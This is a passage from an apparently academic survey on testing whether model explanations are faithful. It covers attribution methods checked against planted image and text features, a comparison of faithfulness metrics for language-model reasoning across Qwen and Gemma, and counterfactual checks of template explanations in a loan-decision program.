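These figures may be too pessimistic. Bhan and colleagues warn that they may have examined too small a part of the models, so a step that appears later in the sentence or in another layer would count as missing. The translation can also be wrong. They present their method as a study of self-consistency that compares an explanation with an interpretation of the model's activity.

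*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) tests whether a model's answer depends on the concepts found inside it, since a concept can be present without affecting the answer. It identifies concepts that are active both when the model answers directly and when it reasons in writing, subtracts them from the model's internal activity, and measures how far the probability of the answer falls. If the probability barely fell, the overlap in concepts would be little evidence of faithfulness.

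### Planting a reason for attribution methods to find

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by deciding what the model will learn. Zhou and colleagues randomly labelled photographs of two similar bird species, so that nothing about the birds could predict the labels. They altered every image with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark or blurring part of it. Any model that does much better than chance must be using the alteration.

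They trained 100 models in this way, and 70 of them were over 95% accurate. For these, nearly all of the attribution should fall inside the altered region. Its share is

Attr%(F) = Σ over *i* in F of |*sᵢ*| / Σ over all *i* of |*sᵢ*|,

where *sᵢ* is the score of pixel *i* and F is the altered region. SHAP was the best of five methods, with an average share of 69%. Since the region covered 40% of the image on average, scattering the scores at random would have achieved about 40%. The methods often found it easier to detect a watermark that was present than one that was absent, so explanations of negative predictions were more likely to mislead.

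Attention weights did much worse on beer reviews. The researchers again assigned labels at random, then replaced every article ("a", "an" or "the") with "the" in reviews labeled positive and with "a" in those labeled negative. The model was over 97% accurate, so it must have relied on these words, which made up 7.9% of the text but received only 8.6% of the attention.

Zhou and colleagues also tested two-part systems in which a selector passes some words to a predictor. DeYoung and colleagues had treated such systems as faithful by construction and did not measure their faithfulness. The selectors did almost perfectly on the simple version of the beer test. In a harder version, only the articles in one half of each review revealed the label, but the selectors often chose uninformative articles from the other half, which would lead a reader to think those words had mattered.

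Planting a reason in the data is a reliable test only if the model can't predict the label another way. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) used an earlier set of images with planted objects, but Zhou and colleagues object that a model could predict some of the labels perfectly from the background alone. An attribution method that correctly ignored the object would then fail the test. *AttributionLab* (2023) avoids this problem by using fully synthetic data, but its models are much simpler than real ones. Failure on such easy cases is a reason to doubt a method, but passing does not guarantee that it will work on a hospital's X-rays.

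### Giving two copies of a model different reasons

Researchers can also test the measures of faithfulness by planting a reason. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) defined a measure's *diagnosticity* as the probability that it gives the more faithful of two explanations the higher score. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) applied this idea to explanations written in sentences.

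Two copies of a language model received different false facts, usually in the prompt. One copy might be told that Rihanna is a researcher and the other that she is a lawyer. Asked whether she is a singer, both should answer "no", but for different reasons. "Rihanna is a researcher" is therefore a faithful explanation of the first copy's answer but not of the second's. A measure earns a point each time it scores the faithful explanation strictly higher than the unfaithful one, so random continuous scores would average 0.50 points per comparison.

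The table gives results for Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, in that order. Where a measure has two versions, "after" and "before" mark whether the explanation comes after or before the answer.

| Measure | Checking facts | Counting objects | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-SHAP, after | 0.554 / 0.540 | 0.551 / 0.466 | 0.475 / 0.560 |
| Helps predict the answer | 0.013 / 0.077 | 0.011 / 0.011 | 0.005 / 0.020 |
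| Mentions an inserted word | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 |
| Cut reasoning short | 0.752 / 0.416 | 0.468 / 0.286 | 0.490 / 0.465 |
| Replace it with dots | 0.824 / 0.280 | 0.432 / 0.266 | 0.515 / 0.470 |
| Add a mistake | 0.493 / 0.405 | 0.579 / 0.417 | 0.440 / 0.550 |
| Paraphrase it | 0.561 / 0.563 | 0.609 / 0.581 | 0.510 / 0.535 |
| CC-SHAP, before | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.490 / 0.540 |

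The table omits a fourth task, on analogies, because planting the facts often failed there. Zaman and Srivastava checked this by comparing how likely the two explanations were under each copy. The faithful one should be more likely, and it nearly always was for fact checking, but for analogies it was less than half the time.

The zeros mostly result from ties. The mention test gives only a pass or a fail, so two explanations of the same answer usually get the same verdict, and a tie earns no point. The test is therefore uninformative here, but it does not systematically favour the wrong explanation. With pass-or-fail versions of the reasoning tests, Qwen's score for dots fell from 0.824 to 0.008. The prediction measure has the same problem, and it concerns only the answer that the model has already given. Its low score therefore does not count against the 2026 study in which observers predicted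 a model's answers to other questions.

The same reason does not explain the continuous measures' weak results. On fact checking, replacing the reasoning with dots worked well for one model, but for the other it usually gave the wrong explanation the higher score. Paraphrasing was the most consistent measure, significantly better than chance in five of eight combinations of model and task, but it never got much above 0.60. No measure was significantly better than chance on the multi-step questions, which are the closest to the reasoning people want explained.

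These results concern verdicts on single explanations, so they don't show how useful Siegel and colleagues' correlation is, which scores a whole set of explanations and was not among the measures compared. But measures that score sets need checking too. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) applied several new measures to two models that should have differed in a known direction. All the measures detected a difference, but one ranked the models in the wrong order.

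### Tests for template explanations

These experiments have to create models whose reasons are known, but a template system's trace already records the steps it took. A program can compare every filled slot with the trace, much as researchers check the signs, ranks and values in a narrative against the attribution table. Parcalabescu and Frank's objection does not apply to this comparison, because the comparison uses the system's internal state directly. CC-SHAP has no role here, because a template's fixed words do not depend on the input.

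The comparison assumes that the decision used the recorded values. Dodge and Burnett's reoffending template reported its figures correctly, but those figures came from a separate calculation. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) offers a suitable test of this assumption, developed for language models that write out an intermediate structure before deciding. Let *m* be that structure, *y* the model's decision, and C an ordinary program that works out which decision the structure implies. The researchers first check whether C(*m*) = *y*. They then edit the structure to *m*\* and check whether the new decision is C(*m*\*). A model that decides by a shortcut instead of using the structure can pass the first check but will tend to fail the second.

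An engineer could do the same with the loan program. For the refused applicant with a debt ratio of 0.3, changing the stored income from 25,000 to 35,000 should produce an approval. If the program still refuses the applicant, it is using another copy of the income or something else, and the template is reporting a value that did not affect the decision.

A template explanation can match the trace and still select the wrong part of it. The income sentence matches the trace for both of our refused applicants, but a counterfactual test on the real program shows that it misleads one of them. Such a test should also change factors that the sentence leaves out, to check whether they affect the decision. For a larger system, programmers can plant a cause and check whether the explanation includes it, as in the target recovery test for behaviour trees. They should also count the irrelevant reasons,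 because a template that printed the whole trace would rarely omit an influential factor, just as a language model can pass the mention test by repeating its input.

Finding out what readers infer from an explanation requires testing readers. A lender could show one group the income sentence and another the version that Darwiche and Hirth would accept, which explains why a higher income would not have been enough. It could then ask both groups what the program would do in other cases. Since the rule is known, the lender can mark every prediction right or wrong without having to ask whether the explanation seemed convincing.
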